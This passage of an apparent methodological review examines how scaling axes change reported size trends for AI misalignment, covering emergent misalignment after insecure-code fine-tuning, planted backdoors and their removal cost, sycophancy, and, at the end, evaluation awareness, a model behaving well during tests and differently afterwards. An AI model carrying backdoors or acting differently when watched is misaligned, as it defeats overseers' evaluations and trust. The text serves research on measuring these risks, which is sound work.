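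Within most families, the first component rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, which is why a single curve of performance against compute fits a mixed set of models badly. Ruan and colleagues therefore split the relationship in two. Each family has its own line from compute to the capability vector, but one formula converts the vector into a result on a new task for all families:

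result on new task = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three component scores. Fitting the formula to known results gives the weights β, the constant α and the maximum h, which was 1 in most cases. The researchers call this an observational scaling law because it uses existing models instead of training new ones.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than Llama-2 7B, and used it to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and multiplying two-digit numbers, which earlier researchers had called emergent abilities because they seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Predictions from the capability vector were much more accurate than those from compute, and predictions from parameter count were the least accurate. The published formulas also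 gave reasonably accurate predictions for 20 models released afterwards.

The vector's advantage over compute has limits. Compute also predicted the average result on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, reasonably well. The vector needed three components to predict reliably across tasks, so its success does not fully carry over to scores that keep only the first. All the tasks measured ability, so the experiments do not show that a capability vector would predict how often a model deceives its users.

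Ruan and colleagues also gave ability a meaningful unit by placing each model on the axis according to how much compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it on a task. Unlike a principal-component score, this figure can go on a logarithmic axis, but it depends on the Llama-2 recipe and on the task.

### Which benchmarks go in

Ren and colleagues' twelve benchmarks do not test programming or agentic work, in which a model takes many steps towards a goal, often using tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* uses a still narrower combination, MMLU (a broad knowledge test) and GPQA. Whether this matters depends on how well such static tests predict agentic work.

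Ruan and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks to predict how models would score on two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They left out the top tenth of models, including GPT-4, and predicted those models' scores accurately. When they left out the top fifth on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low. Programming mattered a great deal, especially on AgentBoard, where the weight on the programming test HumanEval was 3.36 and the weight on MMLU was close to zero (−0.10). On AgentBench the two weights were similar, at 2.63 and 2.34.

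A capability score that omits programming leaves out one of the best predictors of agentic ability. Two models with equal knowledge scores could then get different results on a sabotage test because of programming skill alone, since a model that codes badly looks safe on such a test.

### Floors, ceilings and contamination

Any single benchmark distinguishes models only within a limited range of capability. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the smallest Pythia model gets 25.3% on MMLU and the largest gets 25.6%, which is about chance for questions with four options. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, they get 27% and 70%. Plotting misalignment against MMLU would put all the Pythia models in one vertical column and hide any trend among them. Among stronger models, MMLU distinguishes models better than HellaSwag does. Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B get 87% and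 88% on HellaSwag but 70% and 79% on MMLU.

Combining benchmarks with different ranges largely solves this. Ruan and colleagues found that their first component changes smoothly across at least five orders of magnitude of compute. Combining benchmarks works only while some of them remain hard enough, and GPT-4o already scored 100% on COPA and 96% on PIQA, two of Ren and colleagues' twelve benchmarks. Standardising can make the problem worse, because it divides each score by the spread of results. If every model in a new sample scored between 97 and 99% on a benchmark, a one-point difference, which may be chance, would count as much as a large difference on a harder benchmark.

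Ho and colleagues' S-shaped curve allows for ceilings, but they think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks that almost no model can do. Nearly all the results on such benchmarks lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data, raising its score without making it more capable in general. With twelve equally weighted benchmarks, inflating one result by a standard deviation adds 0.29 to a model's capability score. Inflating two by that much adds 0.58, slightly more than the gap between the Llama-3 8B and Falcon 40B chat models. Neither the principal-component score nor the observational scaling law corrects for contamination, and Ruan and colleagues list this as a limitation.

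### One number for several abilities

Meta made CodeLlama 7B by training Llama-2 7B further on code, which raised its total compute by about a quarter. Its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 13 to 34%, but its scores fell from 44 to 31% on MMLU and from 78 to 61% on HellaSwag. Whether the model became more or less capable overall depends on how much each ability counts. The model stays in the same place on a parameter axis and moves to the right on a compute axis, but it could move either way on a capability axis, depending on the benchmarks.

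The second and third principal components capture some of what a single score loses. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first as general ability, since it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. They interpret the second, which emphasises mathematics and coding, as reasoning. The third mainly reflects programming. The second and third together account for about 17% of the variation, so models with the same first-component score can still differ noticeably in reasoning or coding.

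These interpretations deserve some caution. In the fitted formula for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd, a multilingual test, has by far the largest weight (34.3), while WinoGrande, a related English test, has a negative weight (−8.0). It is hard to believe that language skills help with subtraction and commonsense reasoning hurts it. When benchmarks correlate strongly, a fit can assign odd weights to individual ones and still predict well.

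Ho and colleagues found similar differences between developers when they compared their predictions with real results. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability implied. On GeoBench, an image benchmark, several Claude models did worse than expected and Gemini models did better. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images. If developers also differ in their safety training, the developer becomes a confounder in safety scaling trends.

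### Ability or size?

In psychology, a questionnaire has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this idea to benchmarks. Two mathematics tests should agree with each other, and more closely than either agrees with a geography test. If all tests agree about equally, the results provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

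Kearns argues that the dominant factor in benchmark results is largely a stand-in for model size. The earlier studies that Kearns reviews support this only in part. In a study of 29 models, the factor that explained the most variation in results had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so size accounted for about half of that factor's variation. In another study, of 591 models, size accounted for a quarter of the variation in a general factor. If these figures are typical, size explains a substantial part of the variation in capability scores but leaves much of it unexplained.

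Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, explicitly includes size as an influence on abilities. It also allows each benchmark to have its own errors, for example from unusual wording or a strict answer format. Principal component analysis does not separate out these errors, so they end up in the capability score. When fitted to 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the structured model no longer needed the dominant factor. It also predicted results on unfamiliar tasks more accurately than observational scaling laws did. However, the tasks all come from one benchmark, and Kearns notes that the structured model cannot establish cause and effect, so it cannot show that making a model larger made it more able.

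### Circularity between the axis and the outcome

A capability score can also contain part of the outcome it is meant to explain. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is one of the eight benchmarks in Ruan and colleagues' capability vector. Ren and colleagues treat it as a safety benchmark and leave it out of their score. Plotting TruthfulQA results against a score that includes them would partly compare the test with itself.

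Shared items can be seriously misleading when a score combines few benchmarks, but they matter much less when it combines many. Suppose a score is a plain average of two standardised benchmarks, one of which is the safety measure, and the two are unrelated. The safety measure will still correlate with the score at 1/√2, or 0.71. If the score instead averages the safety measure with seven capability benchmarks that are unrelated to it but correlate with one another at 0.7, the correlation falls to 0.16.

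A safety researcher can easily recalculate the capability score without any benchmark that overlaps with the misalignment measure, then check whether the trend still holds. Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from the capability vector before predicting arithmetic results because it may test the same skills.

Skills that safety and capability tests share are harder to remove. A multiple-choice test of ethics also tests reading, and a model that misreads the question will look unethical. QuALITY, a reading test with long passages that some researchers use in safety work, is not part of Ren and colleagues' capability score but correlates with it at 0.89. MATH, which is part of the score, correlates at only 0.62. A high correlation therefore cannot show whether more capable models behave better or are just better at taking the test.

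Training compute offers a partial check on the capability score because it isn't calculated from test items. Ren and colleagues calculated each safety benchmark's correlation with compute and with the capability score, using the 21 chat models for which they had compute figures. Agreement between the two correlations rules out shared items as the explanation, but not shared skills, since more compute also makes models better at reading and reasoning. Among the base models, the Spearman correlation between compute and the capability score is 0.965, so the two axes put these models in almost the same order.

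## How the choice of axis changes slopes and thresholds

A researcher who knows how parameter count, training compute and capability are related within a model family can convert a trend from one axis to another. The conversion can change the fitted slope and the shape of the curve, even though the underlying data are the same.

Suppose a misalignment measure y grows as a power of the number of parameters N:

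y = k × N^a

If a metric y grows as N^a, where N is parameter count, its exponent on the compute axis depends on how much text each model trains on. When every model in the family trains on the same amount of text, training compute C is proportional to N, so y grows as C^a. Under the compute-optimal rule, the amount of text is proportional to N, so C is proportional to N² and y grows as C^(a/2). More generally, if the amount of text grows as N^t, y grows as C^(a/(1 + t)).

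A capability score behaves differently. If the score S rises by s points with every tenfold increase in parameters, N is proportional to 10^(S/s), and

y = constant × 10^(a × S / s)

If a score rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in parameters, a power law in parameters becomes an exponential in the score. The table shows this for a = 0.60 and a gain of 16 points per tenfold increase.

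| Axis | Change on the axis when parameters rise tenfold | Change in y | What a fit reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | × 10 | × 4.0 | exponent 0.60 |
| Compute, same text for every size | × 10 | × 4.0 | exponent 0.60 |
| Compute, text proportional to size | × 100 | × 4.0 | exponent 0.30 |
| Capability score | + 16 points | × 4.0 | y doubles every 8 points |

The 0.60 from one study and the 0.30 from another describe the same fourfold rise, so a reader who compared them might wrongly conclude that the first behaviour grows twice as fast.

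Power laws suit quantities with no upper limit, such as training effort. The share of harmful requests a model carries out cannot exceed 100%, so researchers often fit a straight line against the logarithm of size instead. The slope of that line converts between axes in much the same way. A slope of 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters stays at 10 per tenfold increase in compute if the amount of training text is fixed, and drops to 5 under the compute-optimal rule.

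Two real model families show the effect on an ability measure. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters that the chip company Cerebras trained at about 20 tokens per parameter. The Pythia models used the same dataset but about 300 billion tokens at every size. On an average of seven commonsense tests, Cerebras-GPT rises from 46.2% at 2.7 billion parameters to 57.0% at 13 billion, and Pythia from 51.3% at 2.8 billion to 56.2% at 12 billion. That is about 16 points per tenfold increase in parameters for Cerebras-GPT and 8 for Pythia. Both gain about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. Each slope rests on only two models, but the factor of two matches the conversion from parameters to compute.

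The ratio of two slopes depends less on the choice of axis than either slope does. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* fits straight lines against the logarithm of size for 18 open models, and finds that the rate of safe plans rises 0.45 times as fast as the rate of workable plans (interval 0.34 to 0.55). If compute grew as the square of size for all the models, both slopes would halve on a compute axis and the ratio would remain 0.45. The ratio can change when the conversion differs between models. For example, the study uses total parameters for mixture-of-experts models, and switching to active parameters would move only those models along the axis.

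### When a rising cost means falling behind

Canale applies the power law to the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target, which the preprint calls the alignment burden:

burden = k × N^α

In this scheme, an exponent α below 1 means that scaling helps, about 1 that safety work keeps pace, and above 1 that the developer accumulates "alignment debt". The threshold is 1 because Canale compares the burden with a budget assumed to grow in proportion to N. If the budget grows as N^β instead, the share that safety work uses changes as N^(α − β), and the threshold becomes β.

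Consider a hypothetical risk that requires safety work proportional to N^1.2, where N is parameter count. If a developer trains every model size on the same text, the pretraining budget grows in proportion to N, and safety work takes a growing share of it. If the developer follows the compute-optimal rule, the budget grows as N², and the share falls as N^−0.8. Plotting this second case against compute halves both the exponent, from 1.2 to 0.6, and the threshold, from 2 to 1, so the share still falls. The result therefore depends on how the budget grows, whichever axis is used. A safety team with constant funding has a budget exponent β of 0, so it falls behind whenever the risk's exponent is positive.

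Canale's first estimate, 0.60 for Pythia classifiers under attack, reuses data that Howe and colleagues published. The models range from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale limited successful attacks to 10% and also required accuracy on ordinary inputs to stay within two points of its starting value. Pythia's pretraining compute is proportional to parameter count, so β is 1. The defence required about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% as much for the largest.

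The exponent depends even on how parameters are counted. Leaving out the embedding weights lowers it from 0.60 to 0.45, because this shifts the smallest models to the left and spreads the same rise in cost over a longer axis. Another problem is that Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest 5. Among the four sizes with equal rounds, the exponent is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

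For a second study, Canale ran the training on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe for every model and a preregistered analysis plan. The original weights stayed frozen while a small added component learned the correction. Canale measured the burden as the number of training examples needed to reach the target, converted to compute. Canale would conclude that scaling helps only if the whole interval, widened to account for multiple analyses, lay below 0.9.

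| Risk | Target | Exponent (widened interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Pythia classifiers | at most 10% succeed | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.89) | scaling helps |
| False answers | at most 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | at most 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | scaling helps |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | at most 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | undetermined |
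| Planted backdoor, trigger known | at most 10% | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | at most 10% | no estimate | undetermined |

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. Canale planted a backdoor in each of five models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the safety training included the cue, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. When the training omitted the cue, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes, which left too few completed runs to estimate a scaling exponent.

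A behaviour can become more common as models grow without becoming disproportionately harder to correct. Before any correction, the smallest Qwen2.5 model agreed with the user's stated view 61% of the time and the largest 96%. The estimated burden of training this away grew slightly more slowly than model size, though the uncertainty interval also includes faster growth. A plot of the agreement rate would therefore give a very different impression from a plot of the correction burden.

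The result for false answers is weaker than it looks. The untrained error rate falls from 53% to 12% across the range, so the largest model starts almost at the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval that reaches 1. Both exponents were calculated with the same simplified rule. A second set of runs on Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters led to the same conclusions for false answers and dispositions. But the conclusion for dispositions depended on the smallest model, and removing it raised the exponent from 0.30 to 0.85.

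The choice of budget also matters for Qwen2.5. Canale compares its exponents with 1, but pretraining settings differ between model sizes, so pretraining compute may not be proportional to parameter count. Testing took 45 to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion or more parameters, and the burden excludes both this testing and the work of finding the failures. Canale measured everything against parameter count and recommends repeating such studies against compute and a capability score.

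### Does a critical scale sit at one point on any axis?

A misalignment measure may also change direction at some scale. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, reports such a change in 63 base models from 16 families, using HellaSwag as a measure of reasoning and TruthfulQA as a measure of truthfulness. For neighbouring sizes within a family, Amin calculates

coupling = change in TruthfulQA / change in HellaSwag

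Coupling is the change in TruthfulQA score per point gained on HellaSwag, so a larger model that gains 10 points on HellaSwag and loses 3 on TruthfulQA has a coupling of −0.3. Amin finds that coupling is negative below a critical scale and positive above it, so truthfulness falls as reasoning improves only below that scale.

The Pythia family is the best-documented case, but its numbers don't fit the claim well. Amin puts the critical scale at 3.5 billion parameters but reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across all eight Pythia models, including two above that size. The correlation could hardly be so close to −1 if truthfulness had recovered much in those two. The interval for the critical scale, 2.9 to 13.4 billion, extends past the largest Pythia model, so the crossing may lie outside the data. Amin also cites the OLMo models, from another laboratory, as independent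 confirmation, but calibrated the boundary formula on their scores. OLMo's TruthfulQA score stays at 31.1% while HellaSwag rises by 13.9 points, a coupling of exactly zero.

Taken at face value, the estimates place the change at different parameter counts in different families. The critical scale is 0.12 billion parameters for OPT, 1.3 billion for Cerebras-GPT and 7 billion for Falcon, a sixtyfold range, and Amin finds no negative region in the Phi and Qwen3 families. Dey and colleagues' paper has the data to check the other axes for three families. The compute figures below use the standard formula, and the widths (the number of values a model uses to represent each token) assume that all three families have Cerebras-GPT's proportions.

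| Family | Critical scale | Compute at that size | Approximate width | HellaSwag at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 0.12 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 800 | below 46% |
| Cerebras-GPT | 1.3 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2,000 | below 39% |
| Pythia | 3.5 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2,900 | about 46% |

OPT and Cerebras-GPT reach their critical scales at nearly the same training compute, but Pythia needs thirty times as much. The match may be a coincidence, since OPT's critical scale is also the size of its smallest model. Widths vary less than parameter counts, but this would be true whatever the cause, because parameter count grows roughly with the square of width. In Cerebras-GPT, for example, a sixtyfold increase in parameters goes with a fivefold increase in width.

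A single capability score does not work as a threshold for every model family either. Cerebras-GPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Pythia with 2.8 billion used almost the same compute (6.3 and 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP) and score 44.7% and 45.1% on HellaSwag. Amin estimates that the Cerebras-GPT model is well above its family's critical scale and the Pythia model is below its own. The Pythia model is close to its critical scale, so a small error in that estimate could remove the disagreement. But the 2.7-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT is also above its family's critical scale, and it scores only 38.6% on HellaSwag.

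Amin proposes that width is part of the explanation, because a narrow final layer, which turns a model's internal state into words, cannot express reasoning and truthfulness at once. Dividing both scores by width makes their correlation positive in all five families tested. In Pythia, it changes from −0.989 to +0.963. But as Amin acknowledges, dividing two scores by the same growing number can produce a positive correlation by itself. In an invented example, HellaSwag rises from 30 to 50% and TruthfulQA falls from 35 to 25% while width grows tenfold. After dividing by relative width, HellaSwag falls from 30 to 5 and TruthfulQA from 35 to 2.5, so the two appear to move together.

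An experiment on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model provides more direct evidence. The similarity between the model's internal representations of reasoning and truthfulness dropped from 0.725 to 0.639 in the final layer, and a wider replacement layer raised it to 0.805. The paper places this model at the critical scale, though one billion parameters is well below the interval it gives for Pythia. The experiment may show a real bottleneck without showing that the bottleneck causes the change in benchmark scores.

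The training recipe seems to matter more than any of these axes. Coupling, measured from the models' internal activations, is 0.025 for Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.830 for Qwen3 at 1.7 billion. Amin attributes the increase to better-chosen training data but notes that other parts of the recipe also changed between the generations.

### Extrapolating beyond the measured range

An exact law makes the same predictions on either axis as long as new models follow the old recipe, but the predictions differ once the recipe changes. Suppose every model in a sweep trained on the same text, and misbehaviour grew with an exponent of 0.60. Parameters and compute fit this sweep equally well. If the developer then builds a model with ten times the parameters and trains it on ten times the text, the fit against parameters predicts a fourfold rise in misbehaviour. The fit against compute predicts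 a sixteenfold rise, because compute has grown a hundredfold. More testing on the original models could not show which prediction is right, because parameters and compute rise together across them. To find out, the developer would have to train some models of the same size on different amounts of text.

Extrapolating with the wrong curve on a capability axis can cause an even larger error. With the same exponent of 0.60, a measure that equals 1 at one billion parameters is about 4 at ten billion and about 63 at a trillion. If the capability score rises by one step per tenfold increase in size, a straight line through the first two points predicts only 10 for the trillion-parameter model. A straight line fits any two models exactly, so at least a third is needed to detect the curve.

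Canale's data give a reason to distrust results from small models in particular, because the slopes steepen with size, as they would if the burden combined several power laws. For risky dispositions, the exponent is 0.48 over the whole range, 0.71 from 3 billion parameters up, and an estimated 0.99 at 72 billion. Going from 72 billion to one trillion parameters would multiply the burden by 3.5 with an exponent of 0.48 and by 13.5 with an exponent of 0.99. Canale did not preregister the additional fits, and the interval for the 0.99 estimate runs from 0.63 to 1.33. Still, the conclusion that scaling helps depends heavily on the smallest models, which are the least like the ones developers will build next.

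The largest model in a sweep strongly influences any extrapolation, and it often has the fewest runs. Canale's only planned sycophancy run at 72 billion parameters needed more than 2,048 examples. Two runs added later, which differed only in their random starting point, needed between 128 and 256. Using all three runs lowered the exponent fitted to models with at least 7 billion parameters from 1.22 to 0.93, across the dividing line.

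A threshold measured in parameters may not correspond to a fixed level of capability. Suppose a behaviour appears once a model is capable enough to understand its situation, and that in one generation this happens at 3.5 billion parameters. If the parameters needed for a given performance halve every three and a half months, the estimate Li cites, the threshold would be near 0.3 billion a year later. A developer who relied on the old figure would wrongly consider a new one-billion-parameter model safe. If the behaviour instead depends on size itself, for example through how much a model can store, the threshold stays at 3.5 billion parameters and newer models reach it at higher capability scores.

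If capability sets the threshold, researchers can study the behaviour with little compute in a small recent model that is unusually capable for its size. If parameter count sets it, no model below the threshold will show the behaviour, however capable it is. It is also unclear which of the two sets the threshold of 200 billion parameters that researchers have reported for emergent misalignment.

A trend can change after a model passes one threshold. Amin reports that coupling weakens again between 30 and 72 billion parameters in six open model families, and that an equation fitted on one side of a transition fails on the other. For the most capable recent models, the paper reports a correlation of 0.72 between a coding benchmark and a science benchmark across 34 models from ten laboratories. Neither benchmark tests truthfulness, so the result cannot show whether truthfulness still rises with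 reasoning at that scale.

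## Why studies of the same behaviour report opposite size trends

Studies that plot the same behaviour against parameter count have found slopes of opposite sign for emergent misalignment and for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In both cases, much of the disagreement comes from which models each study included and how it combined them.

### Emergent misalignment: a rise, a fall and no trend

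Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, which ranged from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained a second copy of each model on secure code with the same recipe. Every fine-tuned model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The size of the effect is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. Fine-tuning on almost anything can wear down a model's safety training, so this subtraction separates the effect of insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

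This effect correlates with model size across the 13 models (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant effect in both of their training runs, which led Schreiber and Goldstein to suggest a threshold above 200 billion parameters. When they repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, the correlation across 12 models rose to 0.90.

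The 200-billion-parameter threshold is not sharp, and it applies to one kind of training data and one rule for counting a result as consistent. Llama-3.1-70B had an average effect of 1.53 points, larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.12, but its result doesn't count as consistent because one of its two runs had a p-value of 0.051. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 also missed significance in one run, although it has 671 billion parameters. The medical data showed no threshold, since every model became significantly more misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters.

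Craig Dickson's 2025 paper, *The Devil in the Details*, reports the opposite trend. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it found a correlation of r = −0.63 (p = 0.07) for models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which they take to mean that larger models were less misaligned. The minus sign alone does not show this, because the sign depends on the order of subtraction. Schreiber and Goldstein's own correlation becomes −0.76 when they use the rate of misaligned answers instead of the alignment score and again subtract the insecure copy's value from the secure copy's, yet it still means that larger models are worse affected. They also put the statistical power of Dickson's test at 49.2%, which gave it about an even chance of detecting a real trend.

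*Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025) compared two sizes of Qwen3. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's account of the paper, fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 42% of the time in the 32-billion-parameter model and 0 to 9% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers in the larger model.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested the same two Qwen3 models and found a slightly larger effect in the smaller one. They fine-tuned eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets, including insecure code and bad advice, and measured eight behaviours such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They expressed each change as a share of the room the behaviour had left to grow:

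shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The shift is the rise in a behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible, so a behaviour that rises from 50 to 75% has a shift of 0.5, and one that rises from 0 to 25% has a shift of 0.25. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift was 0.236 for Qwen3-8B and 0.197 for Qwen3-32B. In the Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion and 12-billion models were nearly equal, at 0.217 and 0.220. The most affected model had 14 billion parameters (0.565), and the least affected had 27 billion (0.001). Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, and their published averages give a correlation of −0.15 with the logarithm of parameter count.

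Even between the two Qwen3 models, the direction of the size trend depends on the behaviour measured. Qwen3-8B shifted more than Qwen3-32B on five of the eight behaviours, including deception (0.408 against 0.334) and dangerous content. The larger model shifted slightly more on the other three: anti-human sentiment, abusive content and help with weapons of mass destruction. A study that measured only anti-human sentiment would have reported that emergent misalignment grows with size in this family, while a study that measured only deception would have reported that it shrinks.

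### How uncertain a correlation from a dozen models is

The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation is the Fisher transformation. Correlations cannot go beyond 1 or −1, so their errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. The transformation stretches the scale to remove most of this:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On the new scale, the 95% interval is z ± 1.96 / √(N − 3), where N is the number of models. For r = 0.67 and N = 13, z is 0.81 and the margin is 1.96 / √10, or 0.62. The interval runs from 0.19 to 1.43, which converts back to correlations of 0.19 to 0.89. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a weak to a very strong relationship with size.

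Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent. Models in the same family, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version, share most of their training.

Dickson's correlation of −0.63, with a p-value of 0.07, implies nine models, and the same formula then gives an interval of −0.91 to 0.06. This does not overlap with Schreiber and Goldstein's interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the two studies cover different model sizes. The next table shows how the size trend in Schreiber and Goldstein's data changes when some models are left out. It uses each model's average effect across runs and the logarithm of its size. These published averages give 0.75 for all 13 models instead of the headline 0.67, which must rest on slightly different inputs, so the rows are best compared with one another.

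| Models included | Number | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.92 |
| All but DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 | 0.11 to 0.90 |
| Only those below 200 billion parameters | 9 | 0.34 | −0.42 to 0.82 |
| Only those up to 32 billion parameters | 6 | 0.10 | −0.77 to 0.84 |

Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two models with the largest effects, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could be driving the correlation. Dropping both makes little difference, because two other large models, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, sustain the correlation. Dropping all four models of 200 billion parameters or more leaves a correlation that could easily be zero. Among models of up to 32 billion parameters, the range Dickson studied, Schreiber and Goldstein's data show no trend, and the interval is wide enough to include Dickson's −0.63. The two studies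 therefore do not contradict each other in that range. The claim that larger models are more vulnerable depends on four models, all much larger than any Dickson tested.

The study by Domingues and colleagues includes no model above 70 billion parameters, so it cannot test the claim about very large models either. It covers only eight models, and its correlation of −0.15 has a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.62. A few more models would not help much, because narrowing the interval to about 0.3 to 0.66 for a correlation of 0.5 takes roughly 70 models, more than anyone has fine-tuned in this way.

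### Total parameters, active parameters or neither

Schreiber and Goldstein count total parameters for mixture-of-experts models, reasoning that all the weights may influence what emerges during fine-tuning. Counting active parameters instead changes the order of the models by size. By the developers' figures, DeepSeek-V3.1 has about 37 billion active parameters and Qwen3-235B has 22 billion, which puts both below the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama models. GPT-OSS-120B has about 5 billion, which puts it below Llama-3.1-8B.

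| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 37 | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 37 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 22 | 1.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 70 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 70 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 3 | 0.67 |

Across the 12 open models, the effect's correlation with the logarithm of size falls from 0.74 for total parameters to 0.57 for active parameters, and the interval around 0.57 starts at zero. The Spearman correlation falls from 0.73 to 0.33. This comparison excludes GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published its design. The original analysis uses a 2024 outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, which has the second-largest effect of all 13 models.

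The lower correlation alone does not make active parameters the wrong axis, since a researcher should not choose an axis for the steepness of its trend. But some separate evidence favours total parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code lowers alignment in both Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, which have 22 and 17 billion active parameters. Chua and colleagues reportedly found no effect of insecure code in the dense Qwen3-32B, which has more active parameters than either. If active parameters determined the vulnerability, the dense model should have been the most affected.

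The same evidence would fit an explanation based on capability, which tends to rise with size. Schreiber and Goldstein did not test a capability score, so their data cannot distinguish the two explanations. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60, and the same after controlling for size), but initial alignment did not predict the gap between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code (r = −0.15).

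The table also shows how much results vary at a fixed size. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters differ by 1.5 points, and the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 differ by 1.9. Both gaps are larger than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B, and neither total nor active parameter count can explain them.

### Training data and training time

Some of the variation comes from the fine-tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same harmful content in different formats, for example turning bad medical advice into code and insecure code into answers to someone asking for advice. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, whichever direction the change went. Medical and insecure-code datasets differ in both content and format, so a size trend found with one may not carry over to the other. This may partly explain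 why Qwen3-32B looks very vulnerable in one experiment and immune in another.

How long a model trains also matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that in most cases broad misalignment increases as the error on the fine-tuning data falls. If large models learn a narrow task faster, they will be further past the point of mastering it after the same number of training steps. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout a run of about 40 steps and looked for the last copy with no significant effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1 this was at step 8, when the model had already learned at least 93% of the task. For Qwen3-235B it was at steps 12 and 24 in the two runs, for Llama-3.1-70B at step 28 and for Qwen3-30B-Base at step 32.

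These steps suggest that smaller models may become misaligned later rather than not at all. If every run had stopped at step 8, the study would probably have found little misalignment at any size. Longer training might have misaligned some of the small models, but the study did not test this. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is an exception to the pattern, as it did not become misaligned until step 36. Schreiber and Goldstein also set the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) separately for each model, so differences between sizes may partly reflect that choice. On GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default reduced misalignment by 76.5%.

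Fine-tuning can miss part of a model. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any of the 13 datasets. They suspect its architecture is responsible, because their fine-tuning method, which trains a small set of added weights, left a large part of the model untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. If so, its place at the bottom of their ranking is weak evidence of how vulnerable a model of 27 billion parameters is. The top of the ranking is uncertain too. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points on general capability tests during fine-tuning, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

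Other kinds of training can produce another slope in the same family. In self-distillation experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the change grew with each increase in model size across Qwen3.

### Evaluation awareness: a power law and its absence

A model that recognises a safety test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Researchers can ask the model whether it is being tested, but it may hold information that it does not state, so they also look at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

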